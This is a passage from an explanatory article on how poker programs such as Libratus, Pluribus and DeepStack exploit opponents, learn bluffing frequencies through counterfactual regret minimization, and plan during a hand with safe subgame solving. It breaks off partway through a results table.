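Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the same problem in heads-up limit hold'em. They typically recorded five million hands of each program they wanted to exploit, built a model of how it played, and computed a strategy to win as much as possible against that model. They then played each strategy against its target and other programs. The table gives some of their results in mbb/game. PsOpti4, an early program, and CFR5, a newer one, both played close to equilibrium, while A60 and A80 were failed experiments that were easy to exploit.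 The averages cover eight opponents.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built to exploit PsOpti4 | +137 | −227 | −231 | −129 |
| Built to exploit A60 | −442 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Built to exploit A80 | −312 | −557 | +1,048 | −148 |
| CFR5 | +36 | +93 | +41 | +56 |

Each exploiting strategy did extremely well against its target and badly against almost every other opponent. A60 could lose more than 2,000 mbb/game, far more than a player who folds every hand, yet it beat every exploiting strategy except the one built for it. CFR5 lost to none of the others, but it won only 93 mbb/game from A60.

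### Trusting a model only so far

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. It is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which a hidden random draw before each hand decides how the opponent may play. With probability *p*, the opponent must play as the model predicts. Otherwise, the opponent knows about the model and can play any strategy. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy if *p* is 0, and the strategy that wins the most against the model if *p* is 1. For any value in between, no strategy that is equally safe in the worst case wins more against the model.

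In the river hand, suppose Ben's model predicts that Anna never bets a weak hand, and only her bluffing is in doubt. If *p* is below about 69%, Anna can bluff often enough when she is free to choose that always folding would be a mistake, so Ben should call two thirds of the time, as in equilibrium. If *p* is higher, she could not bluff often enough even by betting every weak hand, so he should always fold. Hold'em has many such decisions, and the best choice changes at different values of *p*, so raising *p* moves the whole strategy gradually from caution toward exploitation.

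In tests against models of PsOpti4 and A80, Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little profit made the strategies much less exploitable. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested strategies against an actual opponent as well as a model of it, using an overly aggressive program called Orange. As they raised *p*, the strategies won more from the model but eventually did markedly worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, raising *p* made the strategies both more exploitable and less profitable.

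Orange's opponent during the recorded hands also mattered. A million hands of Orange playing against itself were useless for this purpose, because Orange avoided many situations that an exploiting strategy would later force it into. Johanson and Bowling got better data by playing Orange against a program that never folded and otherwise called or raised at random. They also recorded every hand with both players' cards face up, which avoided the problem of folded hands. An agent playing a human would get fewer hands and less information about each one.

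A data-biased response replaces the single value of *p* with a separate one for each decision. The agent relies on its model more in situations where it has often observed the opponent act, and allows for a worst-case opponent elsewhere.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, took another approach for players who meet repeatedly. As Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) summarize it in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, a player tracks the profit gained from the opponent's mistakes, excluding gains from lucky cards, and never risks more than that amount. If Anna calls a bet with a jack in Kuhn poker and loses two chips instead of one, she has given Ben a chip by mistake. Folding every queen risks at most 1/6 of a chip per hand, so Ben can do it for six hands in the same seat without any danger of falling below his equilibrium average.

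Under this rule, Ben can know for certain that Anna never bluffs and still have no safe way to profit from it until she makes a different kind of mistake. Never betting a jack costs her nothing when Ben plays an equilibrium strategy, so it gives him nothing to risk.

### Adapting in larger games

These guarantees are hard to apply to full-sized poker. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that safe exploitation had succeeded in small games, where researchers usually know the equilibrium in advance. Programs for no-limit hold'em have only an approximation, so they are somewhat exploitable even before they adapt to an opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore proposes a looser standard, adaptation safety, which requires only that adapting not make a program more exploitable than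 it was.

A program for a large game cannot examine every way a hand might continue, so it looks a few steps ahead and estimates the rest. Milec and colleagues note that earlier methods assumed the opponent would play perfectly beyond that point, and so could not plan to exploit later mistakes. Their method applies its model of the opponent to the rest of the game as well. In Leduc hold'em, they tested it on an opponent who never bet in the first round and never folded in the second. The new method won 2.3 chips per hand, while the earlier one won 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the improvement was small, from 2.48 to 2.54 chips. Their largest test was a version of Battleships with more than 10^50 possible histories. In every experiment, they gave the program the opponent model instead of having it learn one.

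*AlphaExploitem* learns from the hands it has played, using a neural network that takes them as input. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren trained it against a varied pool of weak opponents. They report that it exploits weak players, including kinds it did not meet in training, and loses nothing against equilibrium opponents. But equilibrium opponents don't adjust their play to exploit weaknesses, so this result cannot show how much the program would lose to an opponent that did.

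According to *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026), a program that adapts to its opponent over a long session faces two dangers. Small risks that look acceptable in each hand can add up, and the program may keep relying on an old record after the opponent has switched strategies. The paper proposes a budget that limits how far the program may depart from a reference strategy over the whole session.

### What Libratus and Pluribus did

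Libratus and Pluribus largely avoided these problems by not trying to exploit their opponents. Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus did not exploit its opponents "to a first approximation", because doing so would have let them exploit it.

Libratus analyzed its opponents' bets mainly to find gaps in its own play. It began with a blueprint strategy, a coarse plan for the whole game that Brown and Sandholm computed in advance. The blueprint covered only certain bet sizes. When an opponent made some other bet early in a hand, Libratus treated it as the nearest size the blueprint covered, which introduced a small error. A professional who found a size that Libratus handled badly could keep using it.

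Each day of its 2017 match against four professionals, Libratus collected the first-round bet sizes that the four used most. It chose three to work on overnight, favouring those that were common and far from any size in the blueprint. It had usually computed good responses by morning and added them to the blueprint. The professionals' search for weaknesses thus helped identify where the blueprint needed improvement. The new responses were approximate equilibrium strategies, so they worked against any opponent.

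As a partial exception, Libratus computed its response to some of these bet sizes by assuming that the opponent would always choose that size. Brown and Sandholm describe this as riskier and even exploitative. To limit the risk, Libratus used such a response only if the opponent bet that size most of the time.

Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not know who its opponents were. The professionals who played it five at a time had more information, because each player kept the same alias throughout and they could study the habits of one another and of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm decided against exploitation partly because it is risky and partly because existing methods, except in small games, needed far more hands than a human does to learn an opponent's habits.

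Neither program read faces or timing. Each worked only from its own cards, the public cards and the betting.

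## How does a program learn a strategy that hides its cards?

Kuhn could solve his game by hand because it leaves only five real decisions. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve that way. Programs usually learn how often to bluff at each one through counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that shifts probability toward actions it would have done better to take. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with some version of CFR.

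### Adding up regrets

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The program plays both sides and starts by choosing every action at random. For every action at every information set, it keeps a running total called the regret. In each round of calculation, or iteration, it works out what the player would have earned by always taking that action there, with everything else in both strategies unchanged. It then subtracts what the player's current strategy earns from the same point, and adds the difference to the total:

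R(I, a) = Σ w(I) × [u(I, a) − u(I)]

Here I is the information set, a is the action, u(I, a) is what the action would have earned, and u(I) is what the current strategy earns. The sum runs over all iterations so far. The weight w(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to I, assuming the player always chooses the actions that lead there. Because the weight leaves out the player's own choices, the program also learns about situations that its current strategy avoids.

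In the next iteration, the player chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret:

P(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b)

R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum covers all actions b available at I. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

The final result is the average of the strategies from all iterations. For each information set, the average gives more weight to iterations in which the player's own choices made it likely to get there:

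Average P(I, a) = Σ r(I) × P(I, a) / Σ r(I)

where r(I) is the probability that the player's own choices lead to I.

### Three updates with a jack

In Kuhn poker, Anna acts first and must decide whether to bet or check with a jack. The weight for this decision is always one in three, her chance of being dealt the jack. This constant weight doesn't affect the proportions, so the figures below leave it out.

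In the first iteration, both players choose everything at random. If Anna bets with a jack, half the time Ben folds and she wins one chip, and half the time he calls and she loses two, for an average loss of 0.5. If she checks, half the time Ben checks and she loses one chip. Otherwise he bets, and she loses one chip by folding or two by calling. Checking therefore loses 1.25 on average, and choosing between betting and checking at random loses 0.875. Betting gets a regret of +0.375 and checking a regret of −0.375, so in the second iteration Anna bets every jack.

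Ben also now always calls with a queen or king, because calling with them earned more than folding against a player who bet at random. Anna's bet loses two chips every time, while a check would lose only one because she has learned to fold a jack. The table shows how her regrets change.

| Iteration | How often Anna bets a jack | Betting earns | Checking earns | Her strategy earns | Regret for betting, total | Regret for checking, total |
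|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.875 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −1.375 | −0.25 | 1 |

In the fourth iteration, Anna never bets a jack. The algorithm has no rule about bluffing. She began to bet every jack because Ben folded often enough that betting lost less than checking, and she stopped because he called too often. Once she stops, she bets only with a king when Ben holds a queen, so he loses whenever he calls and his regret for folding grows. If he eventually calls with fewer than a third of his queens, her regret for betting the jack starts to grow again.

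Anna's strategy in any one iteration can therefore be very poor, but her average strategy improves. Over the first four iterations, she bets an average of 47% of her jacks, which is still too many. With more iterations, her average approaches one of Kuhn's solutions, in which she bets between none and a third of them. Ben has only one equilibrium strategy, in which he bets a third of his jacks after a check, so his average must approach that strategy and he is certain to learn to bluff.

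In the second iteration Anna bets with every card, so Ben never gets to act on his jack after a check. The weight for that decision is zero, so his regrets there don't change.

### What the regrets guarantee

A player's overall regret is how much more they would have earned per iteration by playing the best single fixed strategy against the strategies the opponent actually used. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual information sets. A program can therefore improve each decision separately, without searching through all possible strategies for the whole game.

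In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low overall regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose Anna has won an average of *v* chips per iteration and both players' overall regret is at most ε. Anna can then earn at most *v* + ε against Ben's average strategy, whatever strategy she uses. By the same reasoning, Ben can't hold her average strategy below *v* − ε. If both play their average strategies, Anna therefore earns at least *v* − ε, so she could gain at most 2ε by switching to another strategy, and the same limit applies to Ben.

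Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that overall regret after T iterations is at most

Δ × N × √A / √T

where Δ is the difference between the best and worst possible results, N is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker these are 4, 6 and 2, so the limit is about 34/√T chips. Guaranteeing a regret below a hundredth of a chip would take about 11.5 million iterations. This is a worst case, and CFR often converges much faster.

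With three or more players, the proof fails because one player's loss is not necessarily a particular opponent's gain. Brown and Sandholm explain that CFR still guarantees that average regret shrinks toward zero in any finite game. In the long run, each player does as well as the best fixed strategy would have done against the opponents met in training. CFR also eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative, then those that become always worse once the first are gone, and so on. These properties don't guarantee that the resulting strategy will break even against new opponents.

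### Sampling hands

Each iteration of basic CFR considers every possible deal and every sequence of bets. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided most of this work by sampling the cards. In their largest simplified version of limit hold'em, which had 1.65 trillion states, each iteration visited only 18,496 of them. After 200 million iterations, which took less than two days, the strategy was exploitable for under 13 mbb/game within the simplified game. By then, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. After two billion iterations, the strategy's exploitability was 2.2 mbb/game.

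Libratus and Pluribus used Monte Carlo CFR, which can sample opponents' actions too. In each simulated hand, one player tries every available action while the others choose at random according to their current strategies. The program compares the results and updates that player's regrets, then does the same for another player in the next hand. Because it controls every player, it can simulate how the others would have responded to an action that wasn't taken.

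Many actions in poker are clearly bad, and examining them repeatedly wastes time. Brown and Sandholm made Libratus's training about three times faster by often skipping actions with very negative regrets. Pluribus skipped such actions in 95% of iterations, except on the last betting round or where the action would end the hand.

Another problem is that regrets from the first iterations, when play is nearly random, stay in the totals. Pluribus reduced their influence by multiplying the regrets from iteration T by T, at least in the early part of training. With this weighting, the first of 100 iterations makes up 1/5,050 of the total weight instead of 1/100. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) guess that this made training converge about three times faster, and that their changes to the skipping method contributed another factor of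 two. They did not measure either effect separately.

### Grouping hands and bets

Sampling alone is not enough for no-limit hold'em, because no computer could store a strategy for 10^161 decision points. Programs therefore solve an abstraction, a smaller game that resembles the real one but allows only some bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical.

Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups in each betting round by their chance of winning. To compare hands before all the public cards were known, they averaged the square of each hand's final chance of winning. Squaring favours hands whose prospects are uncertain. A hand whose chance will be even whatever cards come scores 0.25, while one that is equally likely to become a certain winner or a certain loser scores 0.5. Anna's Q♠ J♠ was closer to the second kind on the flop, when she still needed one more spade. A player with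 such a hand will know much better by the river whether to put more chips in. This grouping reduced limit hold'em to 57 million decision points, about one for every 5.6 million in the full game.

Libratus used much finer groups. According to Brown and Sandholm, it treated every hand separately in the first two rounds. In the third round, it sorted 55 million possible combinations of private and public cards into 2.5 million groups, an average of 22 per group. In the fourth, it sorted 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million groups, an average of about 1,900 per group. Brown and Sandholm set most bet sizes at simple fractions or multiples of the pot, largely following earlier top programs. Pluribus considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision.

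A program that follows such a strategy plays all the hands in a group identically, so its bets cannot reveal which of them it has. But the best way to play a king-high flush (five cards of one suit, the highest a king) may differ slightly from the best way to play a queen-high one, and a strong opponent can profit from the difference. A strategy can be almost unexploitable within the abstraction and still lose heavily to someone who uses hands or bet sizes that the abstraction does not distinguish. The convergence proof also holds only if players remember everything they have seen. Libratus's groups left out some details of earlier cards to save memory, so the proof did not fully apply even within its simplified game.

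### The blueprint and what it cost

The resulting strategy is called the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's blueprint in eight days on a single server with 64 processor cores. The computation took 12,400 core hours and less than 512 gigabytes of memory, and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. They used no graphics processors and no records of human play. They could have made a more detailed blueprint with more computing power, but they wanted a compressed copy to fit on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory during matches.

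Libratus's blueprint alone was not much better than its predecessors. Brown and Sandholm tested it against their own Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blueprint lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/game, so the two were about equal. It won by 18 ± 21 mbb/game after they removed actions that it rarely took in the last two rounds, many of which had some probability only because training had stopped too early. But Brown and Sandholm warn that removing rare actions makes a program more predictable and therefore easier to exploit, even if it does better against opponents who do not adjust. In the later rounds of its matches against professionals, Libratus kept these actions and replaced the blueprint with a finer strategy that it computed during play.

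### Counting the bluffs

Most tests of poker programs measure winnings or exploitability. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) instead compares how two kinds of program bluff. One uses CFR, and the other is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from experience to estimate how much each action will earn. Except when it tries random actions during training, a DQN takes the action with the highest estimate, so it always plays the same card the same way in a given situation. It can still bluff by always betting certain weak cards, as the fixed strategy in von Neumann's model does.

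The two programs played a version of Leduc hold'em with a full 52-card deck instead of the usual six cards. Each player gets one private card, and one public card appears between the two rounds of betting. A pair beats any single card. The programs trained against each other for 100,000 hands and then played another 100,000 with the strategies they had learned.

Začiragić and colleagues used two definitions of a bluff. The simpler one was any raise made without a pair and with a private card below a ten. The other was a raise that earned more than checking or calling would, made with a hand weaker than an opponent would expect after seeing the raise. Under both definitions, a bluff succeeded if the opponent folded immediately.

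| Program | Bluffs that succeeded, simpler definition | Bluffs that succeeded, stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

CFR attempted more bluffs than the DQN by both definitions. Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR has to bluff to remain unpredictable, while the DQN raises only when its estimates favour a raise. The two programs' bluffs succeeded at similar rates, which they take as a sign that bluffing comes from the game rather than the algorithm.

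The simpler definition counts many raises that are not bluffs in the usual sense. Before the public card appears, a nine beats 28 of the other 51 cards by rank alone, so a player who raises with it may well have the better hand. By this definition, CFR bluffed most often with sevens, eights and nines. Začiragić and colleagues compare this to human players choosing weak hands that still have some chance of winning. But the same pattern would appear if many of these raises were ordinary bets with decent cards. In von Neumann's model, by contrast, players do best to bluff with their weakest hands.

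The stricter definition is closer to the usual meaning of bluffing, but the study only approximated it. Začiragić and colleagues compared each hand with the average strength of hands that had taken the same action, rather than working out what an opponent would believe. If more than 70% of the raises in a given situation came from pairs, every raise without a pair counted as misrepresentation. They also used payoffs in place of expected earnings. If the payoffs were the results of single hands, a raise was more likely to count as a bluff when it happened to work.

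The CFR program was also far from an equilibrium player. It had trained against the DQN instead of itself, and Začiragić and colleagues acknowledge that it had not converged. Its success rate is only how often this particular DQN folded, and the DQN's is only how often this CFR program folded. The study therefore gives good evidence that both kinds of program learn to raise with weak cards without being told to, but little evidence about how often either would bluff after full training. In his bachelor's thesis, *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em*, Začiragić (2025) describes such bluffs as a by-product of optimal play, not psychological manipulation.

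### Learning without CFR

Researchers have long doubted that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, could find good strategies for games with hidden information. In self-play, each side keeps adapting to the other's latest strategy, and the two can repeat the same cycle without settling, as when players switch from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. CFR averages its strategies over time for the same reason. Several research groups therefore built neural-network methods on CFR and other algorithms from game theory.

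*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) argues that simpler methods do at least as well when tuned properly. Policy gradient methods, of which PPO is the best known, directly raise the probability of actions that turn out well. They limit how far the strategy can change in one step and reward it for staying somewhat random. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO failed in earlier tests partly because researchers rewarded randomness too little.

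They compared seven algorithms in five games, over 7,000 training runs that took more than 345,000 processor hours. The games were a version of Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice they cannot all see, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings and then ran the best five again. The three ordinary policy gradient methods generally had the lowest exploitability, while ESCHER, the one method based on CFR, was not competitive in any game.

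This result does not show that PPO is better than CFR itself, because ESCHER is a neural-network adaptation of CFR that learns from sampled play. The original algorithm keeps a table of regrets and works through the game tree. Rudolph and colleagues used a table-based version of CFR to compute the near-equilibrium reference strategies for their matches. None of their five games was poker, and they stress that four of the five are similar, that they tested only one CFR-based method, and that longer training might have improved all the algorithms.

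In poker, the evidence is less favourable to reinforcement learning. In *BluffJAX*, Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) trained PPO and a relative of the DQN in Kuhn poker. Both did much better than random play but tended to oscillate. Adding a second network that learns the average of past strategies helped, though the results still fell short of equilibrium in Leduc hold'em. In heads-up hold'em, these improved versions usually lost to ReBeL, a program that combines neural networks with CFR, even though they had trained on twice as many samples. ReBeL had the advantage of using the rules of the game to calculate ahead, while the other programs learned only from the hands they played.

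## How does it plan during a hand without revealing its cards?

A blueprint strategy for no-limit hold'em treats many different hands and bet sizes as the same. Once a hand is under way, most of the game's possible situations can no longer occur, so a program can use its computing power to work out a finer strategy for those that remain. This is called search. Chess programs have relied on it for decades, but their method fails when players hide information from each other.

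### Why chess-style lookahead fails

A chess program looks several moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it could reach, and chooses the move that leads to the best result it can force. This works because the value of a chess position doesn't depend on how likely the players were to get there.

In their paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm use Rock-Paper-Scissors to show the problem that hidden moves cause. Suppose Anna chooses her throw first and keeps it secret, and then Ben chooses his. A program playing for Anna looks one move ahead and needs a value for each of her three throws. If it assumes that Ben will play his equilibrium strategy, all three are worth zero. The program may then play Rock every time, since no other throw has a higher value. But Ben can switch to Paper and win every game.

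Rock is worth zero to Anna if she plays it a third of the time, but −1 if she always plays it, because Ben's best response is then Paper. The value of the position after Rock therefore depends on how often she plays each action, and the search was supposed to find those frequencies.

Knowing the equilibrium values exactly doesn't solve the problem. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) changes the rules so that every win or loss involving Scissors counts double. In equilibrium, both players now choose Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20% of the time. But Anna's three throws are still worth zero each, as in the ordinary game. A program that had only these values could not tell the two games apart, so it could not work out the right percentages.

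### Planning for every hand at once

The same thing happens in the river hand in which Anna holds Q♠ J♠, a missed draw. When Ben calls at the equilibrium rate, bluffing earns her the same as checking, so a program that considered only this hand could not determine how often she should bluff. The right rate depends on how many strong hands she would bet in the same situation.

Pluribus computes what it would do with every hand it could hold before acting with the one it has. At the start of a deal, it gives each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands the same probability, for itself as well as for its opponents. These are the probabilities an outside observer would assign without seeing anyone's cards. Pluribus updates them after each betting round.

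According to Brown and Sandholm, Pluribus stays unpredictable by planning for its whole range of possible hands at once. This lets the search find which weaker hands Pluribus should bet the same way as its strongest ones.

### Why the rest of a hand cannot be solved alone

A subgame is the rest of a hand from a publicly known point onward, including every combination of private cards still possible at that point. The right strategy for a poker subgame can depend on parts of the game that the players never reached, so a program can't always solve the subgame in isolation, as it can with the remainder of a chess game.

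*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails, and only Anna sees it. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her 50 cents if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. Or she can play, and Ben guesses how it landed. She loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong.

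If Ben always guesses heads, Anna can sell heads and play tails, for an average of 75 cents. If he always guesses tails, she can play heads and sell tails, for an average of 25 cents. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. On average, Anna then gains 50 cents by playing heads and loses 50 cents by playing tails, the same as if she sold, so she breaks even overall.

If selling heads now costs Anna 50 cents and selling tails earns her 50 cents, Ben should guess heads three quarters of the time instead. The rules of the guessing game are the same, but his strategy has to change with the value of selling, even though Anna has already turned that option down by the time he guesses.

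### Unsafe subgame solving

Suppose Ben starts with a poor blueprint in which he guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits and pays Anna a dollar. Anna is expected to play three quarters of the time when she has heads and half the time when she has tails. Once she has chosen to play, Ben wants to improve his part of the blueprint.

If Ben tries to improve his strategy by trusting the prediction of how Anna will play, he makes it more exploitable. If Anna plays as expected, the coin is heads with a probability of 60%, so Ben should always guess heads. But Anna can respond by selling every heads and playing every tails. She then wins an average of 75 cents, compared with at most 50 cents against the original blueprint.

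In unsafe subgame solving, a program assumes that its opponent has followed the predicted strategy up to the current point, but an opponent who notices this can play differently. According to Brown and Sandholm, all earlier poker programs that searched during play relied on this assumption.

### Giving the opponent a way out

Safe subgame solving produces a strategy that works whatever the opponent did earlier. Libratus does this by solving an augmented subgame, which adds one choice at the start. The opponent receives a random hand, and Libratus receives a hand with the probabilities that its own earlier strategy implies. The opponent can then enter the subgame, or leave and collect the blueprint's estimate of the hand's value there. If the new strategy is weak against some hand, an opponent holding that hand will enter. Libratus therefore has to defend against every hand, including those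 that are unlikely under the blueprint.

Ben can use the same method in Coin Toss. Playing against his original blueprint is worth nothing to Anna with heads and 50 cents with tails, so he offers her those amounts to stay out. Let *h* be the probability that he guesses heads. If Anna plays, she earns on average 1 − 2*h* dollars with heads and 2*h* − 1 with tails. Neither amount exceeds the corresponding offer only if *h* is between 50% and 75%. This rules out always guessing heads, but also the best strategy, which is to guess heads 25% of the time.

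Older safe methods had this weakness. They based the offers on what the opponent could win against the blueprint, which guaranteed that the new strategy would be no more exploitable than the blueprint but often made it too cautious. Libratus instead estimates what each hand would be worth against the best strategy available in the subgame. In Coin Toss, these values are 50 cents for heads and −50 cents for tails. The conditions become 1 − 2*h* ≤ 0.5 and 2*h* − 1 ≤ −0.5. Only *h* = 25% satisfies both, so two correct values are enough for Ben to find his best strategy.

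Real estimates contain errors, and Brown and Sandholm prove a limit on how much harm they can do. Take the least exploitable strategy that Libratus could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, then

exploitability of the new strategy ≤ exploitability of that best strategy + 2Δ

The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which players remember everything they have seen. In Coin Toss, suppose Ben thinks playing is worth 40 cents to Anna with heads and −40 cents with tails, so each estimate is off by 10 cents. He will guess heads 30% of the time. Anna can then sell heads for 50 cents and lose only 40 cents by playing tails, for an average profit of 5 cents, which is within the theorem's limit of 20 cents.

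The theorem compares the new strategy with the best possible one, not with the blueprint, so bad enough estimates could still leave Libratus worse off than before. Brown and Sandholm accepted this risk because a blueprint's value estimates are often much better than its strategy. In a two-round version of hold'em, the second player wins about 37 mbb/game when both sides play perfectly. A simplified game 0.02% as large gave an estimate of 35. But against a worst-case opponent, the strategy from the simplified game would lose 21 as the second player instead of winning 37, and would lose 112 as the first player instead of 37.

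Libratus also guards less against hands that its opponent should no longer have. For example, 7♥ 2♠ is widely considered the worst starting hand, and a player who doesn't fold it has already made a costly mistake. Libratus adds the cost of that mistake to the amount it offers for leaving. The new strategy can then lose a little more to 7♥ 2♠ in order to defend better against hands that the opponent is likely to hold.

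### How much safe solving helped

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in three smaller versions of hold'em, in which they could compute exploitability exactly. Each player had only two bet sizes. The program followed its blueprint until the last betting round and then solved the subgame once. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in mbb/game.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
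|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by at least a factor of four in every game. Unsafe solving did even better in the small game, but in the large two-round game it made the strategy nearly ten times more exploitable than the blueprint alone.

A more detailed blueprint doesn't prevent such failures. The 2017 paper by Brown and Sandholm also reports that, in the large two-round game, unsafe solving reduced exploitability from 284 to 66 mbb/game when the blueprint sorted hands into 200 groups after the flop, and from 165 to 38 when it used 2,000 groups. The severe failure occurred with the finest blueprint, which had 30,000 groups.

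The 2017 paper gives the small game's figures as 9.128, 0.5514 and 2.258, a tenth of those in the table. The lower figures fit that paper's other results better. Its blueprints with fewer groups had exploitabilities of 88.7 and 37.4 in the same game, and one with more groups should be less exploitable. A misplaced decimal point in the later paper may explain the difference. The methods compare the same way with either set of figures.

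### Answering unexpected bets

Early in a hand, Libratus rounds an unexpected bet to the nearest size in its blueprint, as earlier programs did throughout the hand. In the later rounds, it adds the actual bet to the game and solves a new subgame from that point. It offers each opposing hand the value of the best action in the blueprint, so that the opponent gains as little as possible from choosing an unusual size. It repeats this process after every further unexpected bet, a method called nested subgame solving.

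Brown and Sandholm tested this in a two-round game where a worst-case opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot. The program's original plan left out the three-quarter-pot bet. With the best rounding method, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game, nearly twice what a heads-up player loses by folding every hand. Nested unsafe solving reduced this to 148, and nested safe solving to 119.

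Full-sized programs had the same weakness. Moravčík and colleagues report that four programs each lost more than 3,000 mbb/game to a test designed to find flaws in poker strategies. The programs, which included top entries from the 2016 computer poker competition, all relied on simplified versions of the game.

Libratus could also make its opponents face unfamiliar bets. Each time it first solved a subgame in a hand, it could choose a different set of bet sizes, so the humans had to keep adapting.

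Nested solving improved Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8 in full heads-up hold'em. The blueprint alone had scored −8 ± 15 mbb/game (95% confidence interval). With nested solving, Libratus won 59 ± 28 even when it used only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 had prepared for, and 63 ± 28 when it could also use other sizes. Most of the gain seems to have come from planning each hand in more detail, though the margins are too wide to measure the effect of unfamiliar bet sizes. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in its competition by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20.

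### Stopping before the end of the hand

Libratus avoided the Rock-Paper-Scissors problem by always planning to the end of the hand, where the rules determine who wins. This was feasible only when little of the hand remained, usually from the third betting round on. A program that searches earlier, or against several opponents, has to stop partway through and estimate the rest, which is called depth-limited search.

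DeepStack, the heads-up program by Moravčík and colleagues, handles this by making its estimates depend on both players' ranges. Where it stops looking ahead, a neural network uses the pot size, the public cards and both ranges to estimate how much each possible hand is worth to each player. An equivalent network for Rock-Paper-Scissors would take Anna's probabilities as input, so it could value Rock at zero if she played it a third of the time and at −1 if she always played it.

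DeepStack searches with CFR, which changes both players' strategies, and therefore their ranges, on every iteration, so it has to run the network again each time. Moravčík and colleagues solved 10 million random situations with four public cards, allowing only a limited choice of bets, and trained one network on the results. They then used that network to help solve a million situations with three public cards, and trained a second network on those solutions.

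DeepStack looks only four actions ahead, which reduces the game from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. It then considers only folding, calling, betting everything, and two or three other bet sizes, leaving about 10 million decision points. It can solve a game this size in under five seconds on a single graphics card.

DeepStack solves the situation again every time it has to act, instead of storing a blueprint. Between decisions, it keeps only its own range and a list of how much each opposing hand could be worth, which it uses much as Libratus uses its offers. Moravčík and colleagues call this method continual re-solving. It doesn't require estimating which hands the opponent actually holds or rounding the opponent's bets.

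They also prove that DeepStack's exploitability stays below

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of CFR iterations, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and longer searches therefore bring the strategy as close to equilibrium as desired. But the proof requires the search to consider every legal bet, and DeepStack gave this up in order to play at a normal speed.

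### Letting the opponent choose what happens next

Brown and colleagues found a way to stop the search early that takes less computation. Where the search stops, the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the hand, so each position there has several values, one for each strategy.

This solves Rock-Paper-Scissors with double stakes for Scissors. Suppose Ben can choose to always play Rock, always play Paper or always play Scissors. If Anna plays the three throws with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, she earns on average *p* − 2*s* against Rock, 2*s* − *r* against Paper and 2*r* − 2*p* against Scissors. None of these is negative only if *r* = *p* = 2*s*, which gives the correct 40%, 40% and 20%. In poker, the opponent must also make the same choice in all situations they cannot tell apart, because otherwise they would be using information they don't have.

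The method is exact if the opponent can choose among enough strategies, but there are far too many to include them all. Brown and colleagues found that a few were enough for good play when they tested how well a program responded to an unexpected bet in two-round hold'em. With one value per position, it did worse than a program that rounded the bet. With 16 values, it did almost as well as if its plan had included that bet from the start. Searching to the end of the game would have given a slightly better strategy, but the subgames would have been about 10,000 times larger.

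They then built Modicum, a program for full heads-up hold'em that ran on an ordinary four-core processor. Modicum used ten strategies per position at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. The table shows the results, in mbb/game, of three versions against Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer poker competition.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
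|---|---|---|
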